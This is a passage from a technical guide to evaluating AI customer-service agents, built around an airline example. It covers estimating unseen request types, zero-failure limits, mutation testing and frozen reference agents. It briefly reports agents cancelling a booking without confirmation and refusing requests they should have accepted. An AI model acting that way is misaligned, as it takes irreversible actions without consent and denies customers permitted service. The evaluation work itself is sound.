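The total is then 45 + 18 = 63 types, and the airline has seen 45 of the 63, or 71%.

The formula is easiest to understand if all the rare types are equally common. Suppose there are K of them, and each appears λ times on average in 400 transcripts. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, about Ke^(−λ) of them will not appear, Kλe^(−λ) will appear once and Kλ²e^(−λ)/2 will appear twice. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice gives Ke^(−λ), the number not seen. If the rare types are not equally common, the true number of missing types tends to be higher than the formula's answer.

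The same model shows why 3% and 71% can both be right. The ratio of types seen twice to types seen once is λ/2. For the airline this ratio is 4/12, so λ is 2/3, and each rare type comes up about once in 600 conversations. At that rate, the eighteen missing types make up 3% of conversations, and the 71% of types that the airline has seen make up the other 97%.

The gap is even wider in Böhme's main example, in which he fuzzed an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million generated files, the program had taken 447 paths once and 70 paths twice. The chance that the next file would take a new path was about 7 in a million, yet the fuzzer had found only an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours the estimate was 98%.

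The 3% figure is more useful for deciding whether the agent can serve customers now and how many staff should stand by for unusual requests. At a million requests a year, about 30,000 would be of types missing from the sample. The 71% figure is more useful for planning new tests or judging whether the behaviour list is nearly complete. An airline that quoted only the 3% could give the impression that its list was 97% complete.

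A third question is how many new types further reading would turn up, which Eriksson separates from how many exist. Böhme uses a formula for this that combines the two estimates. If f₀ is the estimated number of missing types, m more transcripts should reveal about

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

of them. For another 400 transcripts, the answer is about 9. Multiplying 3% by 400 gives 12, but this is too high because each discovery leaves fewer types to find. The airline would then have seen 54 of the 63 types, or 86%. Getting to 95% would take about 1,050 more transcripts in all, although ecologists usually advise against forecasting beyond a doubling of the sample.

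### Whether a user will meet an undiscovered defect

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate to the decision to release software. It treats each beta tester's report as a random draw from the user population and each distinct defect as a type. The number of defects reported exactly once, divided by the total number of reports, estimates the chance that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed. Böhme's estimates are for machine-generated inputs, so they don't show how often people would run into a problem.

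The paper calls its estimate a conservative upper bound, because some defects seen once are ordinary ones that happened to appear once, and the method counts them all as evidence of unseen defects. But the bound holds only on average. The paper's simulation has 20 equally common defects and draws many samples of each size:

| Reports in the sample | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true value |
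|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

With 25 reports, the estimate was too low almost half the time. The 89% in the third row is about the share of samples in which the testers had already found all 20 defects, so any estimate would have been high enough. In the remaining samples at least one defect was missing, so the true value was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only if at least five defects had been seen exactly once, and the average number of such defects was well below one. The estimate was therefore too low in nearly every sample that had missed a defect. A team that wants a real upper limit should add a margin for sampling error. For the airline, adding 1.645 standard errors to the 3% gives a one-sided 95% limit of about 5%.

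The choice of denominator also matters. In the simulation every draw is an encounter with a defect. Suppose that 1,000 of the airline's customers try a new version, 50 of them meet a defect, and 5 defects turn up only once. Dividing 5 by the 50 encounters gives 10%, the chance that the next defect somebody meets will be new. Dividing 5 by the 1,000 customers gives 0.5%, the chance that the next customer will meet a new defect, and the release decision depends on this second figure.

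Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on synthetic data. The method gives a crash and a cosmetic glitch the same weight, and it needs automatic records of how many users encountered each defect. Public bug trackers don't provide these records. People usually file a defect once, however many users it affects, so almost every defect would look rare.

The estimate applies to the current version of the software. If a payment error ends 10% of the airline's conversations, nobody sees what the agent would have done after the payment in those conversations. Once the error is fixed, customers will reach those later steps for the first time, so the airline should collect new transcripts and recalculate the estimate.

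### The sample and the definition of a type

Both Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that the transcripts are random draws from the use that the airline wants to know about, but its 200 test tasks are not random draws. If the writers had written at least three tasks for each type, no type would appear once, and the estimated chance of something new would be zero. If they had written exactly one task per type, the estimate would be 100%. Either estimate would reflect the writers' plan rather than customers' behaviour. Running each task three times also lowers the estimate, because a type that would have come up once now comes up three times. AgentAssay's path coverage, which relies on Chao1, therefore estimates the paths that the agent could take on the suite's tasks rather than with customers. An airline that has not yet released its agent could use records of customers' conversations with human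 staff to estimate the types of request, though not the agent's behaviour.

Even real traffic is not always a fair sample. A storm can bring 30 customers with the same rare problem in one afternoon, while a month without storms may bring none. Eriksson points out that butterfly catches from different days are more plausibly independent than individual butterflies caught on the same day. In his extreme example, every animal lives in one cave, so an expedition discovers either all of them or none. An airport closure could affect an airline's sample in the same way, by bringing a dozen new types of request at once. Spreading the sample over many days and several seasons reduces this problem, but no formula can predict an event unlike anything in the sample.

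The result also depends on how finely the team divides the types. If each wording counted as its own type, all 400 transcripts would be unique and the chance of something new would be 100%. If there were only three types (bookings, changes and refunds), the chance would be close to zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured the effect on 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors. They divided the recordings into 14 types by activity, then into 44 by adding the sensor's tilt, then into 78 by adding the intensity of the movement. With each finer division, a larger share of the data fell into types with too few examples.

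Changing what counts as a type can raise or lower the estimate. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked language models thousands of times to list mathematical theorems, and estimated how many more each model could name. When only items with "theorem" in the name counted, GPT-4o had named an estimated 59% of the theorems it could name. When lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items also counted, the figure fell to 40%. The same change raised the figure for one Llama model from 84% to 87%. The airline should therefore decide what counts as a type before it starts counting.

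Some transcripts will contain several types, such as a flight change followed by a refund, so the team can count how many transcripts each type appears in. The ratio f₁/n then estimates the average number of new types per transcript, which is at least as high as the chance that a transcript contains any new type.

Both estimates are especially sensitive to labelling errors because they depend on so few transcripts. The 12 types seen once and the 4 seen twice come from only 20 of the 400. If a labeller gave two familiar requests new names, the number of types seen once would rise from 12 to 14, and the estimated number missing from 18 to about 25. Filing an odd request under a familiar name is the opposite mistake, and it hides rare types. In simulations, *Richness estimation with species identity error* (2020) found that misidentified species made estimates from a close relative of Chao1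 too low, and that larger samples did not remove the error. A person should reread all 20 transcripts of rare types and a sample of the other 380.

### Why 71% is probably too high

Chao designed the formula as a lower bound on the total number of types, so it can make coverage look too high. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example of how large the error can be. A language model answered the same question 15 times and gave six different answers, three of them once and two of them twice. They assumed that another 21 answers were possible, each with a probability of 1%. Good–Turing estimated the chance of a new answer at 20%, very close to the assumed 21%. Chao1 estimated the number of missing answers at 2.25 instead of 21. That implies the sample covered 73% of the possible answers, when the true figure was 22%. Chao1 failed because the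 answers seen once were far more likely than the unseen ones.

Böhme saw the problem in long fuzzing runs. After 48 hours on an XML library, the estimates implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but by 800 hours the fuzzer had found over 10,800 on average. On a cryptography library, estimated coverage fell from 93% to 89% between 48 and 100 hours, although the fuzzer was still finding new paths. Early in a run, the estimated total could also be far too high. His fuzzer adapted to its discoveries, which breaks the assumption that each path keeps the same probability.

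*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) treats the reliability of such estimates as an open question and proposes testing 12 estimators on artificial programs whose reachable code is known. It also suggests grouping the same data into larger or smaller units and checking whether the estimate stays about the same, which can be done without knowing the true answer. The airline could compare estimates based on single conversations with those based on whole days.

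Chao1 is also unstable in small samples. If one of the four types seen twice had appeared a third time, the estimate of missing types would be 24 instead of 18, and estimated coverage would be 65% instead of 71%. The airline can reasonably say that it has probably seen no more than about 70% of the types, but it shouldn't treat the 71% figure as precise.

### What zero failures can establish

The agent can also fail on a type that the airline has already seen. Suppose reviewers find no severe failure in any of the 400 transcripts. The 3/n limit for clean trials, known as the rule of three, then applies. It comes from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. Setting this chance to 5% gives the limit:

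(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

For 400 transcripts the limit is 0.75%, which at a million requests a year would still allow up to 7,500 severe failures. The approximation is close even for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) calculates exact limits of 13.9% for no events in 20 trials and 5.4% for none in 54, where the approximation gives 15% and 5.6%.

The limit applies to the average failure rate over all requests, so a rare situation can have a much higher rate. A random sample of 400 requests would probably include none involving a child who travels alone, so the 0.75% limit would not be useful for judging how the agent treats these children. The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, but n must then be the number of tests in the subgroup.

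For very rare failures, adding more ordinary tests soon becomes impractical. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares how much a tester should learn from 520 prompts without a failure when the possible failure rates are higher or lower. Suppose the tester thinks an agent is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time. The 520 prompts lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, they lower it only to about 43%. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure can't halve the odds that the agent has that rate rather than half of it.

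Tests designed to provoke the failure are far more efficient than ordinary prompts. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure makes an unsafe system fail nine times in ten and a safe one fail one time in ten. One trial without a failure is then as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. The airline would therefore learn more from difficult conversations about children travelling alone than from a larger random sample.

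A limit on the chance of success in a single attempt can also be misleading when people try repeatedly. If 300 clean trials put the limit for a fraudulent refund at 1% per attempt, a fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts could still have a 63% chance of success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with several steps, where the risk from repeated attempts depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases. In its example, evaluators test each of four steps ten times, see no successes, and want to be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing all four steps is at most 1%. The evidence supports this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. By the same reasoning, an airline agent that remembers a passed identity check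 gives a fraudster more chances at the next check.

The airline can weight the remaining risk by severity for hazards it has already listed. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) gives each item a weight w and a probability q that a single test reveals it. After k independent tests, the expected weight of the items not yet revealed is the sum of w(1 − q)ᵏ. A severe hazard with a small q makes up most of this total, even if the tests have covered nearly everything else. Nobody can weight a hazard that nobody has thought of, so a 3% chance of a new type could cover only harmless oddities or could include a disaster.

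The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who see no harmful events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If the airline's grader catches only half of the severe failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n, or 1.5% for the 400 transcripts.

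## Planting known faults to see whether the tests notice them

An airline that wants to know what share of failures its tests catch can cause some failures on purpose. It copies its agent, breaks something in the copy, reruns the 200 tasks and checks whether the results get worse. Software testers call this mutation testing and the altered copy a mutant.

Coverage doesn't show whether the tests notice faults, because a task that covers refunds may still pass when the agent refunds the wrong amount. A trial exposes such a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault changes something (here the amount), and the change appears in something the grader checks. Coverage establishes only the first of these conditions. Ordinary software tests have the same weakness. The developers' tests that Xiong and colleagues examined caught 33.6% of planted faults.

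### How to plant a fault

The faults should resemble changes that could happen to the agent. Bhardwaj lists four places to plant them. A tester can delete or reorder instructions in the prompt, remove a tool or give it a misleading description, replace the model with an older version, or cut off part of the context the agent reads. Real incidents are another good source. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking as soon as the customer asked, without waiting for confirmation. The airline could plant a similar fault by deleting the instruction to ask for confirmation. Each copy of the agent should contain only one fault, so the airline knows what caused any change in the results.

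The airline then has to define "noticed", because an unaltered agent also passes a task one day and fails it the next. Bhardwaj counts a fault as noticed if any of the following happens on at least one task:

- The verdict changes, for example from pass to fail, where the verdict rests on repeated trials.
- The pass rate changes by more than a set minimum, and the change is statistically significant.
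- Some other feature of the agent's behaviour, such as the tools it uses, shifts significantly.

With 200 tasks, the "at least one task" criterion is easy to meet by chance. If each task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unaltered copy would trigger about 10 false alarms. The airline should therefore use a stricter threshold for each task and, as a control, run an unaltered copy through the same procedure.

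The detection rate is

faults noticed / (faults planted − faults that change nothing).

Some planted faults have no effect, such as removing the tool for a lounge scheme that ended last year, and no suite could catch them. No general method can identify all of these. Bhardwaj presumes that a fault is harmless if many trials show no significant difference. This is risky if the trials use the suite's own tasks, because every fault the suite missed would count as harmless, pushing the detection rate towards 100%. A person should decide which faults are harmless before seeing the results.

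If the airline plants 20 faults, sets aside 2 as harmless and catches 9 of the other 18, its detection rate is 50%. The nine misses are more useful than the percentage because each one points to a missing test or a weak grader. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system, used at Google since 2014, that shows developers individual uncaught faults in the code they have just changed, at most seven per file, and doesn't calculate a score. The more planted faults developers had seen in a file, the more tests they wrote for it and the fewer planted faults those tests later missed. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but a comparison group of files with only coverage reports showed no such growth in testing.

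The main obstacle is the number of trials, since running 200 tasks five times each for 20 faults takes 20,000. The airline can avoid most of these by first running the tasks that reach the part of the system that each fault alters, and by stopping each comparison once the result is clear. It can also reuse the faults later as drills for the people who act on the test results.

### Faults that the agent works around

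Faults in tools are harder to interpret than faults in prompts, because the agent may work around them. Lin and colleagues planted both kinds in four customer-service agents and had a language model judge the conversations. On average, their tests caught 28 of 32 prompt faults but only 17 of 29 tool faults. They did worst with an online shop's agent, catching 43% of its tool faults. That agent often worked out the correct value from the context, so the judge passed it. At other times it detected that a tool's answer was wrong and transferred the customer to a person, and the judge marked the result inconclusive.

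A pass is reasonable when the customer got the right answer anyway. The airline should record such cases separately, since the same fault might do harm in a conversation with fewer clues. Lin and colleagues planted only faults that could show up in the conversation. A judge who doesn't look at the payment records would miss a tool that silently changes a refund amount.

Planted tool faults can also test the agent itself, but the results then need more careful interpretation. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents false information in 1,191 runs, such as a message that a flight change had succeeded when it hadn't. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. In only 17 of these, the evidence appeared before the agent first used the information. In the other 27, the agent may have been careless not to check sooner, but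 it had seen no evidence against the information when it first used it.

### Fourteen kinds of fault in multi-agent systems

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted faults in the same parts of a system that their earlier coverage measure counts: agents, tools, bans and hand-overs. They used ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for making agents. Together the workflows had 49 agents, 47 tools and 403 items to cover. The 14 kinds of fault were:

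| Part altered | Faults |
|---|---|
| Hand-overs between agents | Remove one, send it to the wrong agent, reverse it, add a needless one |
| Tools | Take one away from an agent, substitute another, make one return errors or malformed data, rename one |
| Bans on using a tool | Remove a ban, turn a ban into a permission, ban a tool that the agent needs |
| Agents and their instructions | Remove an agent, swap two agents' instructions, delete an agent's instructions |

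These gave 1,873 possible faults. Kahani and Bagherzadeh capped the number of each kind of fault and tested 1,084 altered versions. They ran each test three times and used the majority result, which took 29,601 runs in all.

There were three criteria for whether the tests had noticed a fault. Under the structural criterion, the altered system uses different tools, makes different hand-overs or has different calls blocked. Under the outcome criterion, it refuses a request it used to complete, takes different steps, or takes the same steps in a different order. Under the safety criterion, an agent successfully calls a tool it was not allowed to use in the original system. If the tool that looks up answers starts returning errors, for instance, the agent still calls it, so the fault may go unnoticed under the structural criterion. It is noticed under the outcome criterion because the agent can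 no longer answer the customer.

The study compared four suites. Three represented ordinary practice: a developer's quick check of everything within two hand-overs of the first agent, a task-success suite with one or two tests per agent, and a suite with tests for a random tenth of the 403 items. The fourth had a test for every item.

| Suite | Structural (983 faults) | Outcome (1,010 faults) | Safety (177 faults) |
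|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick check | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random tenth | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Every item | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores in the last row result partly from how faults are counted. A fault counts towards the total only if at least one test aimed at the altered part exposes it, and the full suite contains all of those tests. Under the structural criterion, this rule excluded 101 of the 1,084 planted faults, so the full suite caught 91% of them all. Some of the 101 may be harmless, and others may need a test that isn't on the list. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore use the full suite as a reference point for measuring how much the other suites miss.

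The gaps between the suites partly reflect their size. For one small workflow, an airline's customer-service system, the full suite had 13 tests, while the task-success suite had 5 and the random suite had about 1. The experiment can't show how well 13 randomly chosen tests would have done.

The criteria are also more sensitive than an ordinary pass rate because they compare transcripts. A suite that records only passes and fails would probably catch fewer of these faults. But natural variation between runs can be mistaken for a planted fault. If an agent follows its usual course in 70% of runs, an unaltered copy has about a 22% chance of departing from it in at least two runs out of three.

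Removed bans were the hardest faults for two of the three ordinary suites to catch. By the outcome criterion, the quick check caught 28% of them and the task-success suite caught 20%. The random suite caught 19% of removed bans but only 11% of faulty tools. Ordinary requests seldom give an agent a reason to do what a ban forbids.

In this experiment, removing a ban did not by itself make the tool available, so faults that only removed a ban could not cause a forbidden call and are not among the 177 in the safety column. Those 177 faults came from turning bans into permissions and from replacing tools with forbidden ones. Even the best ordinary suite missed 44% of them. The airline should therefore write a test for each ban, such as one in which a customer asks the booking agent for a refund. All the runs used GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model, and current models may attempt forbidden calls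 more or less often.

### The largest drop that a fault can cause

A suite can contain the right tests and still hide a fault if the airline looks only at the overall pass rate. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, shows how to calculate the largest possible effect in advance. Suppose a suite has N tasks, and b of the tasks that a fault can reach pass before anyone plants it. At worst, all b of them now fail. Tasks that were already failing can't lower the pass rate any further, and tasks that the fault doesn't reach stay as they were. The fault can therefore lower the pass rate by at most

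ceiling = b/N.

The airline's suite of 200 tasks has 12 for refunds, and 10 of them pass. If refunds stopped working completely, the overall pass rate could fall by at most 5 percentage points, from 90% to 85%. The largest possible drop is 66.5 points for bookings, 18.5 for flight changes, and 0.5 for children travelling alone, which only one task covers.

A five-point drop is easy to miss. If eight other tasks happen to go from pass to fail in the new run and eight go from fail to pass, then 18 tasks have got worse, including the ten broken by the fault, and eight have got better. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 13. Weighting the results by traffic helps, because refunds are 20% of the airline's requests but only 6% of the suite's tasks. A refund fault can then lower the score by up to about 17 points.

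The calculation assumes that the airline knows which tasks the fault affects. A broken refund tool could also cause failures in flight changes that involve a partial refund, so the drop could exceed 5 points.

### Yadav's seven faults

Yadav planted seven faults in an airline agent from the benchmark τ²-bench and ran two suites once on each version. One suite had 50 hand-written tasks, and the other had 90 that a language model generated from the airline's policy. A fault counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 points and the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. The table gives the change in points, with an asterisk for each detection and a dash where Yadav could not identify the affected tasks.

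| Fault | Hand-written, all tasks | Hand-written, affected tasks | Generated, all tasks | Generated, affected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour cancellation rule deleted | +6 | +31 | −4 | – |
| One policy condition reversed | −6 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation tool removed | +4 | −43* | −8 | −67* |
| Tool parameter renamed | −12 | −12 | −10 | – |
| Every customer sent to a person | +2 | +12 | −14* | −11 |
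| Policy cut to its first 40% | −14 | – | −2 | −8 |
| Conversation cut to the last four turns | +8 | – | +4 | – |

Judged by the overall pass rate, the generated suite detected one of the seven faults and the hand-written suite detected none. For five of the faults, Yadav could trace the affected tasks well enough to calculate the most they could change the overall pass rate. For four of those five, this maximum was no higher than the 10-point detection threshold on either suite, so the traced tasks alone could not have caused a detection.

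Removing the cancellation tool had the clearest effect. Seven of the hand-written tasks needed the tool, and the three that had passed before now failed. This was the largest loss the fault could cause, 3 of 50 tasks or 6 points. Yet total passes rose from 25 to 27, because five more of the other tasks happened to pass. The same thing happened with an online shop's agent when Yadav removed its tool for exchanging delivered orders. All six tasks that needed the tool and had passed before now failed, but the total rose from 20 to 21 out of 48.

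The fault showed up once the comparison was limited to tasks that needed the tool. On the seven hand-written tasks, passes fell from three to none, a drop of 43 points. Yadav then ran those tasks three more times on each version. The altered agent failed all 21 trials, but the original passed only 3 of 21, all on the same task. Two of its three earlier passes had been lucky, and the drop shrank to 14 points. The tool was certainly broken, but the first run greatly overstated how much the original agent could do with it.

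Scoring by behaviour missed other faults:

- Reversing a policy condition changed too few results on the tasks that it affected.
- Cutting the policy to its first 40% affected 51 of the 90 generated tasks and could have cost 49 points. The pass rate on those tasks fell by only 8, which could be chance.
- Renaming a tool's parameter produced a 12-point drop on 25 hand-written tasks, also within the range of chance. No generated task named the tool, so Yadav had nothing to score separately there.
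- Sending every customer to a person changed behaviour throughout the suite, not just on tasks about transfers. The share of hand-written conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%. With the online shop, the overall pass rate fell by 17 points although Yadav had traced no affected tasks at all.

The result also depended on the grader. Checks of the final database showed no significant harm from the forced transfers, while a model that read the transcripts marked the airline's agent down by 22 points. In some tasks the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that transfers everyone to a person passes the database check.

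Deleting the cancellation rule raised the agent's score on the 13 tasks that involved it. The original agent had applied the rule too broadly and refused requests it should have accepted. If an altered agent scores higher, the original may therefore have a problem.

Yadav planted only one fault of each kind in the airline agent, used the same model for the agent, the simulated customer and the judge, and decided to score by behaviour after seeing the main results. The results also depend on the 10-point threshold. At 5 points, only one of the five traced faults has a ceiling that low, although the generated suite detects just one more fault. At 15 points, neither airline suite detects any faults.

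An airline looking for real faults also has a harder job than Yadav, who knew which tasks to look at. If it checks all 60 policy rules separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it should expect about three false alarms per run. Partial failures are also hard to detect. If the refund tasks fell from 10 passes out of 12 to 6, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. It makes sense to rerun those tasks several times before deciding that the agent has got worse.

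### Faults chosen by outsiders

The people who write a suite are poorly placed to choose faults for it, because they tend to think of the problems they wrote tests for. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (Xu and Tao, 2026) demonstrated this with software that assembles the messages in an agent's chat window. A correct version of the software passed all 11 checks in the suite, and a version with many faults failed eight. Teams often take this kind of result as proof that a suite works.

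Xu and Tao then removed a single safeguard, the step that discards messages delivered twice. The software still passed all 11 checks, including two that were supposed to test repeated delivery. A second safeguard, which rejects messages with an old sequence number, had stopped the duplicates first, so the tests had never shown whether the removed step worked. The gap had gone unnoticed in the version with many faults because other checks failed.

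They added a twelfth check, froze the suite and recorded a digital fingerprint of it to prove it stayed the same. An outside reader who knew the system and the titles of the checks, but not the test inputs, then specified ten new faults. The suite caught five. The reader was trying to get past the checks, so 50% isn't an estimate of how many everyday faults the suite would catch.

The tests missed the five faults for two reasons. Three of the faults never made any difference while the tests ran. For example, one treated session names as the same if they differed only in capital letters, but no test used two such names. The fourth and fifth faults corrupted the software's internal records without changing anything that the checks examined. New inputs or better checks could have caught these two, but only new inputs could have caught the first three.

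The airline can sort its own misses in the same way. If a planted fault mixes up passengers with the same surname, and no task includes two such passengers, the airline needs a new task. If a fault writes a false note in the customer's file, and no grader reads the file, the airline needs a better grader.

Xu and Tao listed seven ways in which inputs could differ, identified the five that the suite lacked, and predicted which missed fault each new input would expose. They added the five inputs without changing what the checks looked for, and the suite caught all ten faults. The predictions were correct, but the list came from studying the same five misses, so the result doesn't show how well the repaired suite would catch new faults. To test that, the airline would need another outsider to plant a different set of faults.

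### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The detection rate is useful only if tests that catch planted faults also catch real ones. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software. Andrews (2005) found that faults generated by a program were similar to real faults, while those that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, so detection rates from hand-picked sets may be too low. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, question whether a planted fault that looks like a real one in the code also behaves like one.

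Petrović and colleagues checked 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed. For 1,043 of them (about 70%), they could plant a fault in the affected code that the old tests missed but the tests added with the fix caught. If a developer had seen that planted fault earlier and written a test for it, the test might well have caught the real bug.

They examined 50 of the remaining bugs by hand. For 27, more varied planted faults could have helped. For the other 23 they saw no obvious fault to plant, often because the problem was in a configuration or a specification. In their experience, planted faults can show whether a program carries out a method correctly, but not whether it is the right method. Similarly, the airline can delete a rule from the agent's instructions and see whether any tests fail, but if the rule is wrong, the tests will probably contain the same mistake.

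Researchers also disagree about how well coverage and detection rates predict whether a suite will find real bugs. A larger suite tends to cover more, catch more planted faults and find more real bugs, so all three can rise together simply because there are more tests. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited two earlier studies in which the correlations largely disappeared among suites of equal size. Their own study used over 100,000 tests written by 11 language models for 318 Java methods with known bugs.

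When the models wrote tests from correct code, the models whose tests caught more planted faults also tended to find more real bugs. The correlation across models was 0.62 or 0.86, depending on how Zhao and colleagues combined the results, and it mostly stayed moderate to strong when they held the number of tests constant. The correlation was weak among suites written by the same model. The share of planted faults caught may therefore be better for comparing different ways of writing tests than for judging small changes to one suite.

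When the code already contained the bug, coverage was a poor guide to whether the tests would find it. The models often wrote tests that required the faulty behaviour. Planting faults couldn't reveal this, because the method starts from tests that the original code passes. An airline that copies its expected answers from its agent's current transcripts would make the same mistake. Its suite could detect a high share of planted faults while enforcing the agent's existing errors.

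The dispute is partly about method. *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes substantial confusion over whether and how researchers should control for the number of tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports planted faults caught both in total and per test, because the suites it compares differ so much in size. In one case, one suite has 4 tests and the other has 81. The airline could report both figures whenever it adds tests.

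None of these studies of agents compares a suite's detection rate with the failures customers later encountered. The airline can start collecting this evidence itself. After a real failure, it can plant the same fault in a copy of the agent, run the suite as it stood before the failure, and find out whether the tests missed the fault or some tests failed but the overall pass rate hid those failures.

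## Rerunning a fixed set of tasks to tell a changed agent from a changed test

Suppose the airline's agent passed 90% of the 200 tasks in March and 91% in September, and in between the team rewrote its prompts and moved it to a newer model. The test may have changed too. For example, the simulated customer may now run on a different model, or the test server may have less memory. The team can't tell from the two scores whether the agent improved by one point, or improved by more while the test became harder.

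To find out, the airline can keep the 200 tasks unchanged as a fixed cohort and run a second agent on them at both dates. This frozen reference agent keeps the same model, prompts and tools throughout. Suppose the four scores are:

| | March | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in service | 90% | 91% | +1 |
| Frozen reference agent | 90% | 86% | −4 |
| Gap between the agents | 0 | +5 | +5 |

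Each comparison isolates something different:

- Between March and September, the reference agent stayed the same. Apart from chance, its 4-point fall comes from the test.
- The agent in service may have changed along with the test, so its 1-point rise combines the two effects.
- In September both agents ran on the same test. Apart from chance, the 5-point gap comes from the agents.

Subtracting the reference agent's change from that of the agent in service removes the effect of the test:

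(91 − 90) − (86 − 90) = +5 points.

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It suggests that the test became 4 points harder and that the agent in service improved by 5 points instead of 1. It assumes that the change in the test affected both agents equally. If the new simulated customer writes very short messages, and only the reference agent, with its old prompts, handles them badly, the correction overstates the improvement of the agent in service.

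### What to record and hold fixed

| Item | What to record for each run |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings such as reasoning effort, date of the run |
| Prompts | Full text, including the policy document |
| Tools | Names, descriptions, parameters and code |
| Agent harness | Memory, context limits, retries, maximum number of steps |
| Computing limits | Processors, memory, time limit, number of trials running at once |
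| Outside data | Flight database, date on the test system's clock, model and prompts of the simulated customer |
| Grader | Code or model version, instructions, pass mark |

Every row must stay fixed for the reference agent. The first four rows may change for the agent in service, because those are the changes the airline wants to measure. The last three describe the test and should be the same for both agents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that everyone who publishes an agent's score attach a similar card describing the agent harness.

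The model is often the hardest item to keep fixed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some suppliers change the model behind a name without notice. The researchers also had to repair several agents after OpenAI stopped accepting one setting for two of its models.

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave GPT models the same tasks with the same prompts over 18 months. The models predicted band gaps, which affect how materials conduct electricity. The largest deviation from a model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. The researchers trace the 43% to a change in the GPT-4o service on 20 November 2024. The smaller variations could reflect unannounced changes or chance. These tasks were single questions, but an agent that calls a hosted model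 many times per task faces the same problem.

The airline would therefore do better to build its reference agent on a model whose weights it can download and store. That model may be weaker than the one in service, but this isn't a disadvantage, because a reference agent that passes nearly every task couldn't show that the test had become easier.

### Noise between identical runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that an unchanged agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs of each agent, although a single run may be enough to detect a ten-point improvement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reported that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. Variation of that size could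 account for the improvements of two or three points that developers often report.

Some tasks are noisier than others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated runs on four tasks and measured how consistently the same configuration met the threshold for success. Consistency was 0.86 overall but 0.73 on a redshift estimation task.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides the variation in results into two parts. The between-task variance, σ_b², arises because some tasks are harder than others. The within-task variance, σ_w², arises because the agent is inconsistent on the same task. With N tasks and T trials of each, the standard error of the pass rate is

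SE = √((σ_b² + σ_w²/T)/N).

Suppose the reference agent always passes 135 of the airline's 200 tasks, always fails 5, and passes each of the other 60 three times out of four. It then passes 180 on average, with a between-task variance σ_b² ≈ 0.034 and a within-task variance σ_w² ≈ 0.056. To estimate how the agent would do on new tasks from the same source, the airline can run each task five times instead of once, which reduces the standard error from 2.1 percentage points to 1.5. More trials can't reduce it below 1.3, because these 200 tasks may be easier or harder than others from that source.

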